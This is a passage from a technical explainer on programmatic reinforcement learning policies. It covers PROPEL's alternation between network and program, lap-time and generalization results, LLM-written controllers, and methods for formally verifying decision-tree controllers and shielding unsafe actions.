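The program took 13% longer than the network to complete a lap on the easier track and 45% longer on Aalborg. Its branches made almost no difference to lap time on the easier track and saved six seconds on Aalborg, so most of the program's performance came from the PID controller.

The programs were slower than the networks but steered more smoothly. On the easier track, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. Verma and colleagues also blocked the engine-speed and position sensors at random. With a blocking probability of 50%, the network crashed after 21 metres on that track and the program crashed after 1,976 metres.

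A single projection sometimes loses little performance. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports simple programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the policies they imitate. On a pendulum task in the 2019 paper, however, NDPS scored −436 and a DDPG network −133, where closer to zero is better. The setups differ, but the contrast suggests that the loss depends on the language and the search as well as on the task.

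The gap arises partly because the network is trained without regard to what a short program can express. As with the shallow tree on the pothole road, the program that most closely imitates an excellent driver may drive worse than some other program.

### How PROPEL alternates between network and program

PROPEL, the algorithm in the 2019 paper, projects repeatedly and trains the network as a correction to the current program. The combined policy is

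h(s) = π(s) + λ · f(s)

where π is the program, f is the network and λ is a small positive number that limits the correction. In outline:

```
1  π ← a simple hand-written program
2  for t = 1 to T:
3      hold π fixed, and train f by policy gradient
       to lower the expected cost of h = π + λf
4      project h onto the programs: fit a new π to
       h's actions with a DAgger-style loop
5  return π
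```

In the earlier example, the program's output was 0.18 at a steady engine speed of 0.40. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the trained network outputs 0.5 in that state. The combined policy then outputs 0.23. The projection could match this by raising the target speed from 0.45 to about 0.464, but that would also change the output in every other state near the centre line. The new program keeps only the parts of the network's correction that the language can express. The next network starts from this program, so training can search for improvements that the language may express better.

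In line 4, h serves as the oracle. PROPEL can also start from a trained network, which it projects to get the first program. Verma and colleagues describe NDPS and VIPER as degenerate versions of PROPEL that stop after that first projection.

### Mirror descent and the regret bound

The theory treats PROPEL as an approximate form of mirror descent, a method for minimizing a function over a restricted set. Here the function is a policy's expected cost, and the set is the class of programs. Each iteration takes a gradient step to lower the cost, possibly leaving the set, and then projects the resulting policy back to the nearest program. The gradient step uses a neural network because policy gradients work on networks even when programs have none.

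Mirror descent generalizes what "nearest" means. It starts from a bowl-shaped function R and measures separation by the Bregman divergence

D(u, v) = R(u) − R(v) − ⟨∇R(v), u − v⟩

This is the height of R above its tangent at v, measured at u. With R(x) = x²/2, u = 3 and v = 1, it is 4.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 2, half the squared distance between 3 and 1. Other choices of R give other measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probability distributions. PROPEL's experiments mainly use squared distance, so projecting h means finding the program whose actions have the smallest squared difference from those of h.

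Let J be the expected cost of a policy, π* the best program in the language, and π₁ to π_T the programs from T rounds. With a suitable step size, Verma and colleagues prove that

E[average of J(πₜ)] − J(π*) = O(σ · √(1/T + ε) + β)

The left side is the expected regret, which is how much worse these programs perform on average than the best one. On the right, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, which are noisy because they come from a limited number of runs. The bias β bounds their systematic error, which arises partly because PROPEL computes gradients only for the network. The projection error ε bounds the distance between the program the search returns and the true nearest program.

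More rounds reduce only the 1/T term. If σ is 1, β is 0 and we ignore the constants hidden by the O, a perfect projection gives a regret of 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. With a projection error of 0.01, the regret is 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1. The errors do not accumulate from round to round, but because of the square root, a small projection error leaves a regret much larger than the error itself.

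The theorem does not bound the distillation gap, because it compares the learned programs with the best program rather than with a network. The term ε measures how far the search falls short of the program nearest to h and leaves out the distance from that program to h. The regret could therefore be zero even if the language were too limited for any program to drive the car without crashing.

### Where the assumptions fail

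The proof requires the cost to be convex over policies, so that a policy halfway between two others has a cost no higher than the average of theirs. Driving easily violates this assumption. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, both may have zero cost, but a policy that averages their steering hits the obstacle. Convexity is more plausible among policies that all pass on the same side, and a small λ helps keep PROPEL within such a neighbourhood.

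The set of programs must also be convex, but the average of two short programs may not be a short program. Verma and colleagues point out that allowing a random choice among programs makes the set convex. A random choice between left and right does avoid the obstacle. But PROPEL adds the outputs of the program and the network, so the cost must still be convex over those sums. A random mixture would also be harder to verify than a single short program.

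Another theorem shows that the projection error shrinks as the DAgger loop collects more runs. Like the guarantees behind VIPER, it assumes a convex imitation loss, but the loss is not convex for programs with branches. It also assumes a finite set of actions chosen at random during exploration, whereas steering and acceleration are continuous.

The theory also gives limited guidance on λ. When λ is zero, the network has no effect and the program never improves. Yet in a version of the bound specific to PROPEL's update, regret falls as λ shrinks, which would make zero the best choice. This simplified bound omits a term from the proof that grows as λ approaches zero.

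### Lap times and crashes

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five TORCS tracks, with 25 training runs per method on each. The initial program was a hand-written PID controller that never crashed, but on the tracks the networks could complete, it took two to four times as long per lap as they did. Each entry in the table gives the median of the runs' best lap times in seconds, followed by the share of runs that crashed. "Crash" means more than half of the runs failed to complete a lap.

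| Method | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| DDPG network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
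| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

On the first three tracks, PROPEL's programs were 6% to 13% faster than those from NDPS but 19% to 46% slower than the networks. PROPEL's trees were no slower than the networks on two of the three. The programs' more restrictive language therefore still leads to slower driving, even with repeated projection.

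The difference in crashes comes mostly from the controller each method starts with. The controllers from NDPS and VIPER imitate DDPG networks and crash exactly as often as those networks. When PROPEL started from DDPG networks instead of the hand-written program, its programs crashed in 68% of runs on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, the same rates as the networks. On the other three tracks, these PROPEL programs were 10% to 15% faster than the NDPS programs. Repeated projection therefore improves speed, but PROPEL needed a reliable initial controller to complete the hardest tracks.

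PROPEL also improved on a single projection in two smaller tasks. On a hill-climbing task with an underpowered car, the network scored 97, the NDPS program 67 and the PROPEL program 96. On the pendulum, the network scored −133, the NDPS program −436 and the PROPEL program −188.

An SMT solver took 0.49 seconds to prove that the accelerator program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings. This smoothness property concerns the program alone, without a model of the car, so it does not establish that the car stays on the track. Later methods restrict the projection to programs with a safety proof.

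### Whether programs generalize better than networks

Both papers also report that programs transfer better than networks to tracks outside their training. In the 2018 paper, the NDPS programs completed all four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. The 2019 paper tested policies from each of the five tracks on the other four. In the median run, PROPEL's programs completed a lap in 10 of the 20 combinations, its trees in 5 and the networks in 2. These totals exaggerate the contrast, because the networks trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 usually could not complete their own tracks. Excluding policies trained on those two tracks, the programs completed 5 of 12 combinations and the networks 2 of 12.

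Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the 2018 programs transferred well because they drove slowly. They retrained networks with the reward

β · V · cos θ − |V · sin θ| − V · |d|

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track and the others penalize drifting and driving off-centre. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 makes speed less attractive relative to those penalties.

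Of 30 networks trained with the cautious reward on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. They took 1:17 per lap, even longer than the NDPS program. About three quarters of the 13 completed one unseen track, and about two thirds completed the other. Only 4 of 15 networks learned Aalborg, but all four completed both of its test tracks. These results refute the claim that networks cannot transfer between these tracks, although training often failed and the four successes on Aalborg are a small sample. PROPEL's results also fit the explanation that slower policies transfer better, since its trees were faster than its programs and transferred less often. But the trees also represent policies differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of speed.

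A network's inputs and simplicity can matter as much as the choice between a network and a program. In Karel, a grid world with a simple robot, an earlier study compared programs that sensed only the neighbouring cells with two networks, one that saw the whole grid and one that had the programs' limited view plus a memory. Both networks scored poorly on large grids. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the limited view and its own last action instead of a memory. After training on grids of at most 12 × 12, it achieved a full score on 100 × 100 grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the earlier study's programs.

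On a parking task, policies were tested on 100 positions that were tighter than those in training. Two of 30 programmatic policies handled all of them, while none of 15 networks did. The average success rates were 16% for programs and 18% for networks, so neither type generalized reliably.

Programs had a clear advantage in a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall is not enough. A language model searching for Python programs found breadth-first search, a shortest-path algorithm that works on a maze of any size. A network with memory scored only 0.09 out of 1, even on mazes of the size it was trained on. The comparison favours the program because it read the full map of walls and the goal's position, although the maze was meant for an agent that senses only nearby cells.

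The 2026 version of the study, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, identifies two conditions for generalization: the policy class must contain a policy that generalizes, and the learning algorithm must be able to find it. Networks can represent nearly everything that a language of PID controllers and threshold tests can express, so the 2018 and 2019 results are weak evidence that the program representation itself improves generalization. A language with queues and loops is more likely to help, because it can express algorithms that networks often fail to learn from data.

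### Programs written by language models

Recent methods replace the neural oracle with a language model that writes candidate programs. Because the model was trained on existing code, its proposals are much better than arbitrary programs, which weakens the original reason for imitating a network. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, give the model images of each policy's behaviour so that it can diagnose failures and revise the code. They report results comparable to PPO-trained networks on a lunar-landing task and a car-racing task.

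*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) introduces PromptPO, in which a language model receives Python descriptions of the states, actions and reward, but not of the environment's dynamics. The model writes ten policies per round, and the best policy and its results guide the next round. PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning baseline in 15 of 19 environments and needed fewer interactions in 14. It often wrote proportional controllers, the simplest form of PID control, and tuned their constants. It did worse than the baselines on simulated robots that require a torque for every joint.

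In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes formulas that compute quantities such as body posture, and a random numerical search fits the matrix that turns them into torques. On half-cheetah, the resulting controller scored 3,959, close to the 4,014 scored by VIPER's 9,757-node tree, though the two scores may come from different versions of the task. On two other locomotion tasks, the controllers moved less than four metres in 1,000 steps and earned much of their reward just by staying upright.

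The same study tests robustness more directly in the game Flappy Bird. The programs kept working without modification under stronger gravity and with a narrower gap between pipes. When other changes to the physics made them fail, refitting only the constants often restored full performance. Reversing gravity required a new program, since no choice of constants could make the old structure work.

A language model may have seen solutions to standard tasks during training, which complicates these comparisons. *EliteTable* (2026) also acknowledges this possibility for its own program search. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that PromptPO had reproduced a published maze layout, so they replaced the maze with a new one. They also generated five random grid worlds. PromptPO matched the baselines on these, although both failed on two of the five, so memorization probably does not explain all of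 its success.

*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that its evolved programs earned a lower average reward than neural policies but were more reliable on safety-critical measures. General-purpose code can also be harder to verify than the 2019 programs. In the random grid worlds, PromptPO's policies ran a planning algorithm at every step, using transition probabilities estimated from earlier runs. A proof about such a policy must cover the planner's loops and the estimated probabilities, whereas a proof about PROPEL's accelerator program only has to cover two cases of fixed arithmetic.

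## The case for proving a tree safe before deployment

The main reason to accept a distillation gap is that engineers can prove the tree safe before it controls anything. The proof can take hours of computing, but afterwards only the tree runs, and each decision takes a few comparisons (at most two for the three-leaf cart-pole tree).

A shield's guarantee covers the combination of the network, the component that checks proposed actions, and the rule that chooses replacements. To verify a tree, the solver examines the same thresholds that later control the vehicle. Verification can also reveal problems earlier, while engineers can still change the tree, because a failed proof often comes with a counterexample.

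Decision trees are well suited to proofs because they have finitely many leaves. Each leaf covers a box in the state space and assigns one action to it, so inside that box the closed loop is the environment under a constant action. A proof can treat each leaf as a separate case and apply standard tools to it.

### Following a set of states through the tree

The point on a line from the earlier example moves 0.1 to the right if x is at most 0 and 0.1 to the left otherwise, and any state with |x| above 0.5 is unsafe. If the point can start anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, the starting interval contains the tree's threshold at 0. The verifier therefore splits the interval there, applies the tree's action to each half and joins the results.

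| Step | Before the step | Left half, after moving right | Right half, after moving left | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 maps into itself at the third step, so later steps can produce no new states and the point stays between −0.3 and 0.3 forever. The calculation found an invariant without anyone having to guess one.

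With several state variables, two boxes rarely join into a single box, so verifiers keep the pieces separate, and their number can grow with each step. In this example there would be two pieces after the first step and four after the second. Three of those four lie inside the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, so the verifier can drop them without losing any reachable state. König and colleagues' verifier does this, but only for pieces that come from the same action.

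A threshold test splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes, but the system's motion can turn a box into a shape that is not a box. Suppose an object's position and velocity both lie between 0 and 1, and each step adds the velocity to the position. The new position lies between 0 and 2, but only an object with velocity 1 can reach 2. A box around the new states also contains position 2 with velocity 0, which no object can reach. These errors build up from step to step.

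König and colleagues use zonotopes, symmetric shapes with slanted sides, as an alternative to boxes. A zonotope can represent linear motion exactly, so it preserves the link between position and velocity. But a threshold in the tree usually cuts it into pieces that are not zonotopes, and the verifier must enclose each piece in a slightly larger zonotope. Boxes work better when the tree makes many cuts, and zonotopes work better when the dynamics tie the variables closely together.

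### Turning the closed loop into a formula

Another method describes a whole run in one formula and leaves the case distinctions to an SMT solver. One step of the point on a line becomes

(x₀ ≤ 0 and x₁ = x₀ + 0.1) or (x₀ > 0 and x₁ = x₀ − 0.1)

with one bracket per leaf. A second copy links x₁ to x₂, and so on up to the horizon. The formula also requires that x₀ lie in the starting interval and that at least one later state be unsafe. If the solver shows that no numbers satisfy all of this, the tree is safe for that many steps.

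Bastani and colleagues applied this method to trees they had trained with VIPER. Their first example was a simplified version of Pong without an opponent. A ball bounces without losing speed off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player loses if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position.

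A proof for a fixed number of steps would not rule out a later loss, so Bastani and colleagues chose a property that can be applied repeatedly. They assumed that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, which means it needs at most 40 steps to travel down the screen and back. The solver searched for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, every ball that starts in the upper half returns, and the same argument applies to its next descent. A formula covering 40 steps therefore proves that the tree never loses.

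The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in simulation, but the solver found a losing run, and the proof succeeded only after a small repair. Each verification took just under five seconds. This speed depends on the game as well as the tree, because the ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces and SMT solvers handle linear arithmetic well.

Cart-pole's equations contain sines and cosines, which Bastani and colleagues replaced with a linear approximation that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. They also limited the proof to 10 steps of a 200-step episode. The solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that a tree with a single test keeps the pole within its limit for those 10 steps if all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. This result is much weaker than the one for Pong because it covers so few steps and applies to the approximate equations. To strengthen it,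 Bastani and colleagues suggest finding an invariant set, as in Pong, and using linear upper and lower bounds on the true dynamics.

### Proving that the pole settles

Keeping a pole within limits is a weaker requirement than bringing it to rest. Control theorists call a system stable if every run that starts near a target state approaches it over time. The set of starting states from which runs approach the target is a region of attraction.

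The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function V, which plays the role of energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and always decreasing as the system moves. Suppose that a closed loop obeys ds/dt = s³ − s, with the target at s = 0. Take V = s². By the chain rule,

dV/dt = 2s · (s³ − s) = −2s² · (1 − s²)

This is negative whenever s is between −1 and 1 but not 0, so a run that starts at 0.9 approaches the target, while one that starts at 1.1 moves away from it. The proof needs no simulation and holds for runs of any length.

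For a system with four variables, Bastani and colleagues had to find V and check a polynomial inequality over a whole region. They used sum-of-squares optimization, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². They first found a V that works for the linear approximation, then searched for the largest ρ such that V decreases at every state where V is at most ρ, except the target.

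The method requires polynomial dynamics, and a tree's jumps between actions are not polynomial. Bastani and colleagues therefore gave each leaf a linear function of the state instead of a fixed action. Only one leaf contains the upright position, and the method applies there because the controller inside that leaf is a single linear formula. For the tree's region, they take the part of that formula's region of attraction that lies inside the leaf's box. This isn't always enough, because a run can leave the box while V is still falling. Choosing ρ so that the whole set with V at most ρ fits inside the box solves the problem.

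The first tree tested on cart-pole was not stable, and neither was the network it had learned from. Both earned the maximum return, which a controller can do even if the pole sways forever, as long as it doesn't fall. An iterative linear quadratic regulator then replaced the network as the oracle. This classical method computes actions from the equations of motion and is stable near the target. A three-node tree learned from it passed the stability check in 3.9 seconds, for a fifth-degree polynomial approximation of cart-pole.

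The proven region includes every state whose four variables are within 0.03 of zero. These states fill only about 13% of the standard starting box, which extends to 0.05. An alternative that checks the conditions point by point ran for more than ten minutes and verified a region 10¹⁵ times smaller. At the time, Bastani and colleagues knew of no other method that could prove stability for a network.

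### How wrong can a sensor reading be?

Bastani and colleagues also checked robustness, which requires no model of the environment. A policy is ε-robust at a state if changing every variable by up to ε leaves its action unchanged. To find the largest such ε for a tree, the verifier computes the distance from the state to the box of each leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. The distance to a box is the largest change that any single variable needs to reach it.

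In a state with angle 0.01 and angular velocity 0.1, the three-leaf cart-pole tree pushes right. One of the two "push left" leaves requires an angle of at most −0.014, which is 0.024 away. The other requires an angular velocity of at most −0.201, which is 0.301 away. The tree therefore still pushes right as long as both readings are off by less than 0.024.

Bastani and colleagues ran this check on the 769-node tree for Atari Pong, whose dynamics they did not have. For each of five randomly chosen states, the check took under 2.9 seconds, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They also analysed a Pong network with Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017, which took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. The tree's ε values were accurate to 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for the network's.

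Tree size also affects verification time. The 7,967-node tree that DAgger needed for the same perfect score took 36 to 40 seconds per state. Five states are a small sample, and network verifiers have improved since 2017, so the exact ratio is weak evidence about current tools. Robustness is also a limited guarantee, because it concerns one decision at a time and a tree that robustly picks the wrong action still passes.

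### Why no method settles every case

Safe behaviour over many steps is harder to verify than robustness, even for trees. Schilling and colleagues proved this for the simplest environment they could define, which just adds the action, a list of numbers, to the state. They asked whether the closed loop reaches a goal without entering a forbidden state.

With a finite horizon, the question is PSPACE-complete. It is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input and no limit on time. Every known algorithm for these problems can take exponential time. Without a horizon, the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every tree.

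Both proofs show that a tree can simulate a computer. For the finite case, Schilling and colleagues use a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape of fixed length. Each cell of the tape has a state variable that stores its symbol, and two more variables store the machine's internal state and its position on the tape. The tree tests the internal state, then the position, then the symbol at that position. The leaf it reaches carries out the machine's next move by adding fixed numbers to the state variables.

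Suppose the machine is in state 0 at cell 1 and reads a 1, and its rule is to write a 0, enter state 2 and move one cell right. The tree's leaf for this case adds −1 to the cell's variable, 2 to the internal state and 1 to the position, so each control step performs one step of the computation. The closed loop reaches its goal exactly when the machine accepts its input, so a fast verifier for trees would also quickly determine whether any such machine accepts its input. The tree can be small. The paper's example, with three internal states, three cells and four symbols, requires 36 leaves.

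The undecidability proof uses a machine with two counters that can grow without limit. Its program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The machine needs only three state variables, one for each counter and one for the current line. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a computation will end.

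These results concern the worst-case tree, and a tree trained to balance a pole is unlikely to encode a computer. The calculation for the point on a line settled an unbounded question in three steps. In practice, the greater obstacle is that sets split. A tree with ℓ leaves can cut each set into as many as ℓ pieces at every step, so k steps can produce ℓᵏ sets, or about 850 billion for three leaves and 25 steps. The actual number depends mostly on how often the reachable set straddles a threshold, and a set that falls entirely into one leaf at each step never splits.

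### Checking between the control steps

A controller acts at intervals, but the machine keeps moving in between. A quadrotor could leave its safe corridor just after one decision and return just before the next. A proof that covers only the decision times would miss this. Schilling and colleagues developed the first algorithm that verifies a tree-controlled system in continuous time.

The algorithm keeps a list of sets of states, each with a time. It takes one set from the list and passes it down the tree. If every state in the set satisfies a test, the set goes down one branch. If none does, it goes down the other. If only some do, the algorithm splits the set in two. Each set that reaches a leaf then evolves for one control period under that leaf's action. The algorithm computes all the states the set passes through during the period and checks them for safety. It also computes the states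 at the end of the period and adds them to the list.

The algorithm follows nonlinear motion using Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds its error. For example, for t between 0 and 0.2, sin t equals t with an error of at most 0.0014. Since the polynomial includes time as a variable, evaluating it over the whole period gives the states the system passes through, and evaluating it at the last instant gives the end states.

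Most of the lost precision comes from cutting the set of reachable states at the tree's tests. A curved set is hard to divide exactly, so the algorithm puts a box around each part, and the boxes include states the system cannot reach. The algorithm can skip a cut when both sides of the test lead to the same action.

The algorithm can also prove safety with no time limit. If the sets at the start of some control period all lie inside earlier ones, it has found every reachable state. This happened for the cart-pole tree, so the guarantee that the angle stays within 0.06 radians holds forever. The sets repeated only in the angle and angular velocity, which is enough because the tree tests nothing else and the pole's motion in this model doesn't depend on the cart's position or velocity.

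| System | Nodes in the tree | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | reaches the end of the corridor without leaving it | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 5 | pole stays within 0.06 radians forever | 15 s |
| Acrobot, a two-link arm | 7 or 9 | tip swings up to the required height | 101 or 113 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | reaches the hilltop within 132 steps | 7 s |

For the quadrotor, the tree's verification time can be roughly compared with that of the network it imitates. Other researchers had already verified the network, but they had to divide the starting set into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for the whole starting set at once. The table lists their average time of 84 seconds. They also mention a time of 6.5 minutes, which is still shorter than the fastest of the 16 network runs. The tools and computers differed,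 so some of the speedup may not be due to the tree.

Designing the verifier for trees also matters. Schilling and colleagues gave the cart-pole system to JuliaReach, a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. JuliaReach handled four control periods in 22 seconds but got stuck on the fifth, when it first had to split a set of states.

Their method has limits too. All the trees except the quadrotor's are tiny, and a first attempt to verify cart-pole starting with the pole hanging down failed. That task requires a large swing before any balancing, so the reachable set would probably cross many more thresholds.

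### Adding up many trees

A single small tree may be too crude to control a complicated system, but an ensemble of trees is more expressive. Each leaf of each tree holds a score for every action, and the policy adds up the scores and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose three trees score two actions (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5). The totals are 12 and 14, so the policy takes the second action, even though the first tree scores the first action much higher.

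Summing the outputs of several trees makes verification harder, because the action then depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Twenty trees with 16 leaves each have up to about 10²⁴ combinations, although most are impossible because their threshold conditions contradict each other.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, check groups of states instead of going through states or leaf combinations one at a time. Predicate abstraction groups states that have the same answers to a few chosen yes-or-no questions. A solver then determines, for every pair of groups, whether the policy can move the system from some state in the first to some state in the second. For the point on a line, the question "is |x| at most 0.5?" produces two groups. The tree never moves the point from the safe group to the unsafe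 one, which completes the proof.

A path from a starting group to an unsafe one may be a false alarm, because it can enter a group at one state and leave from another. The method therefore checks whether a real run follows the path. If none does, it adds a question that separates the two states and tries again.

The solver has to answer many queries about the ensemble, so its speed is crucial. Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, which was at least ten times faster than the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest tasks. Veritas accepts only constraints that keep each variable between two limits, but the method also needs conditions such as y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues express these conditions by adding trees to the ensemble. In some of the states that violate the condition, each added tree gives the action being checked a penalty so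 large that the action can't be selected.

The ensembles had learned from neural networks. In most tasks they chose the same action as their teacher in nearly all states and scored about as well. The exception was a logistics task, based on an Airbus application, in which arriving aircraft parts must reach a factory in the right order and at least one storage rack must stay free. The ensembles were usually orders of magnitude faster to verify than the networks. Several took seconds to prove safe, while verification of their teachers was still running after 12 hours.

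Jain and colleagues trained two ensembles to imitate an unsafe network that steers a small robot by laser distance sensors and must keep it from driving into a wall. Both ensembles were safe because they turned in the last step before the wall, where the network drove on. The researchers call this a coincidence, since the training gave the ensembles no reason to deviate from the network. The result illustrates that an imitator does not inherit its teacher's safety or lack of it, so it needs its own proof.

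Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, return to following sets of states forward, but for systems whose variables are whole numbers within fixed limits. They write every number in binary and store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph of tests on single bits that stores identical branches only once. Such a graph can represent millions of states compactly. At each step, the search groups the current states by the action the ensemble chooses for them, then applies each action to its group. It ends when it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. The search does not over-approximate the sets, so a verdict of unsafe is as reliable as a verdict of safe.

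Working out which states lead to which action takes the most computation. One version does this for the entire state space before the search begins. It stops early when the outcome is certain, for instance when one action leads by 13 points and the remaining trees can close the gap by at most 12. The incremental version repeats the computation at each step, but only for the states the search has just reached. The table gives times in seconds for some of the harder policies. A dash means the method exceeded 12 hours or 4 gigabytes of memory. The column for advance computation shows the fastest variant. Blocksworld is a block-stacking task.

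| Task | Trees, depth | Predicate abstraction | Search, regions in advance | Search, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 6 | 20, 8 | 3,153 | – | 138 |
| Blocksworld 6 | 10, 10 | 2,118 | 430 | 12 |
| Blocksworld 8 | 5, 6 | – | 8 | 10 |
| Blocksworld 8 | 30, 8 | 12,140 | – | 1,459 |
| Blocksworld 8 | 30, 15 | – | 4,339 | – |
| Blocksworld 8 | 20, 8 | – | – | – |
| Transport | 20, 15 | – | 3,472 | – |

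Predicate abstraction settled 26 of the 30 policies, and at least one version of the search settled 29. For the remaining policy, the search ruled out unsafe runs of up to 28 steps. The size of an ensemble does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify, since the unsettled policy has fewer trees than two of the settled ones in the same task. Binary decision diagrams do not apply directly to systems with continuous variables, such as cart-pole. Predicate abstraction can handle continuous variables, as the robot experiment showed, but Jain and colleagues had to replace the robot's nonlinear sensor behaviour with an over-approximation.

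### Rewriting a network as a tree

The trees discussed so far only approximate the networks they came from, so a proof about a tree may not hold for its network. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert a network into a tree that chooses the same action in every state. Engineers can then verify the tree and deploy the network, because a proof about the tree's actions also holds for the network's.

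The conversion works for networks that choose from a finite set of actions and use the ReLU function, max(0, z), in their hidden neurons. Such a neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once each neuron's mode is known, the network is a linear formula. A tree can therefore test the neurons one by one and then compare the actions' final scores.

Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single hidden neuron, which outputs z = max(0, x). The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and z. If x is at most 0, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, and the first action wins. If x is positive, the third score is x, so the first action still wins up to 0.001 and the third wins beyond that. The resulting tree has three leaves:

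```
if x ≤ 0:            action 1
else if x ≤ 0.001:   action 1
else:                action 3
```

An SMT formula for the network needs an extra variable for z and several conditions to define it, while a formula for the tree contains only x and the action. The difference grows with the number of neurons. In general, each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of the state variables with a threshold, so the boundaries are slanted and methods that rely on boxes do not apply directly.

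A naive conversion would branch on every neuron, doubling the tree each time. Chang and colleagues add a branch only if some state can reach it, which they check by solving a small linear program. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the tree's size then grows polynomially with the network's width. With four inputs and two hidden layers, doubling the width still multiplies the bound on the tree's size by 256. The networks in the experiments were small, and each conversion took less than a minute.

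Chang and colleagues proved that the tree and the network give the same output for every input, so any safety proof for one holds for the other. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding on a real computer could make the two give different outputs in states very close to a boundary.

When Chang and colleagues computed reachable sets a few steps at a time, they could verify the tree up to 21 times faster than the network on mountain car, but only up to twice as fast on cart-pole. They also tried to put a whole run into one formula. On mountain car, with the one-neuron network, they could verify up to 38 steps for the network and 64 for the tree within 60,000 seconds. On cart-pole, they could not verify either beyond 10 steps in that time.

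An exact conversion simplifies the description of a policy but preserves its behaviour, including every small region where the action changes. An imitation can remove those regions, as when VIPER replaced a cart-pole network with a tree of a few leaves. The modest speed-up on cart-pole suggests that imitated trees are easier to verify in large part because they behave more simply. This simpler behaviour is also why they can perform worse than the network.

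## The case for overriding unsafe actions at run time

A shield lets engineers keep the network, which may perform better than a simpler imitation of it. They can also retrain the network without repeating the proof, because the proof concerns only the shield.

A shield can override unsafe actions from the first step of training, when the policy is nearly random and most likely to do damage. Distillation can't protect the system during training, because the tree doesn't exist until the network has finished learning.

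### Safety as a game against the environment

A system with momentum can pass a point of no return before anything unsafe happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such points from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators for time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so the formula

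G( (open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed) )

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.

The abstract model describes how the water level can change and leaves out details irrelevant to the rule, such as the heater's energy use. It must include every change the real tank can make, and it may include others.

The rule and the model together define a game between the environment and the controller. At each step, the environment picks any change the model allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the run ever breaks the rule. For the tank, this game has 602 states, which record the level and how long the valve must stay in its current position.

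To solve the game, an algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the rule. It repeatedly removes every state from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set, until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe forever. The winning region resembles an inductive invariant, but each of its states only needs to have some safe action, whether or not a particular policy chooses it.

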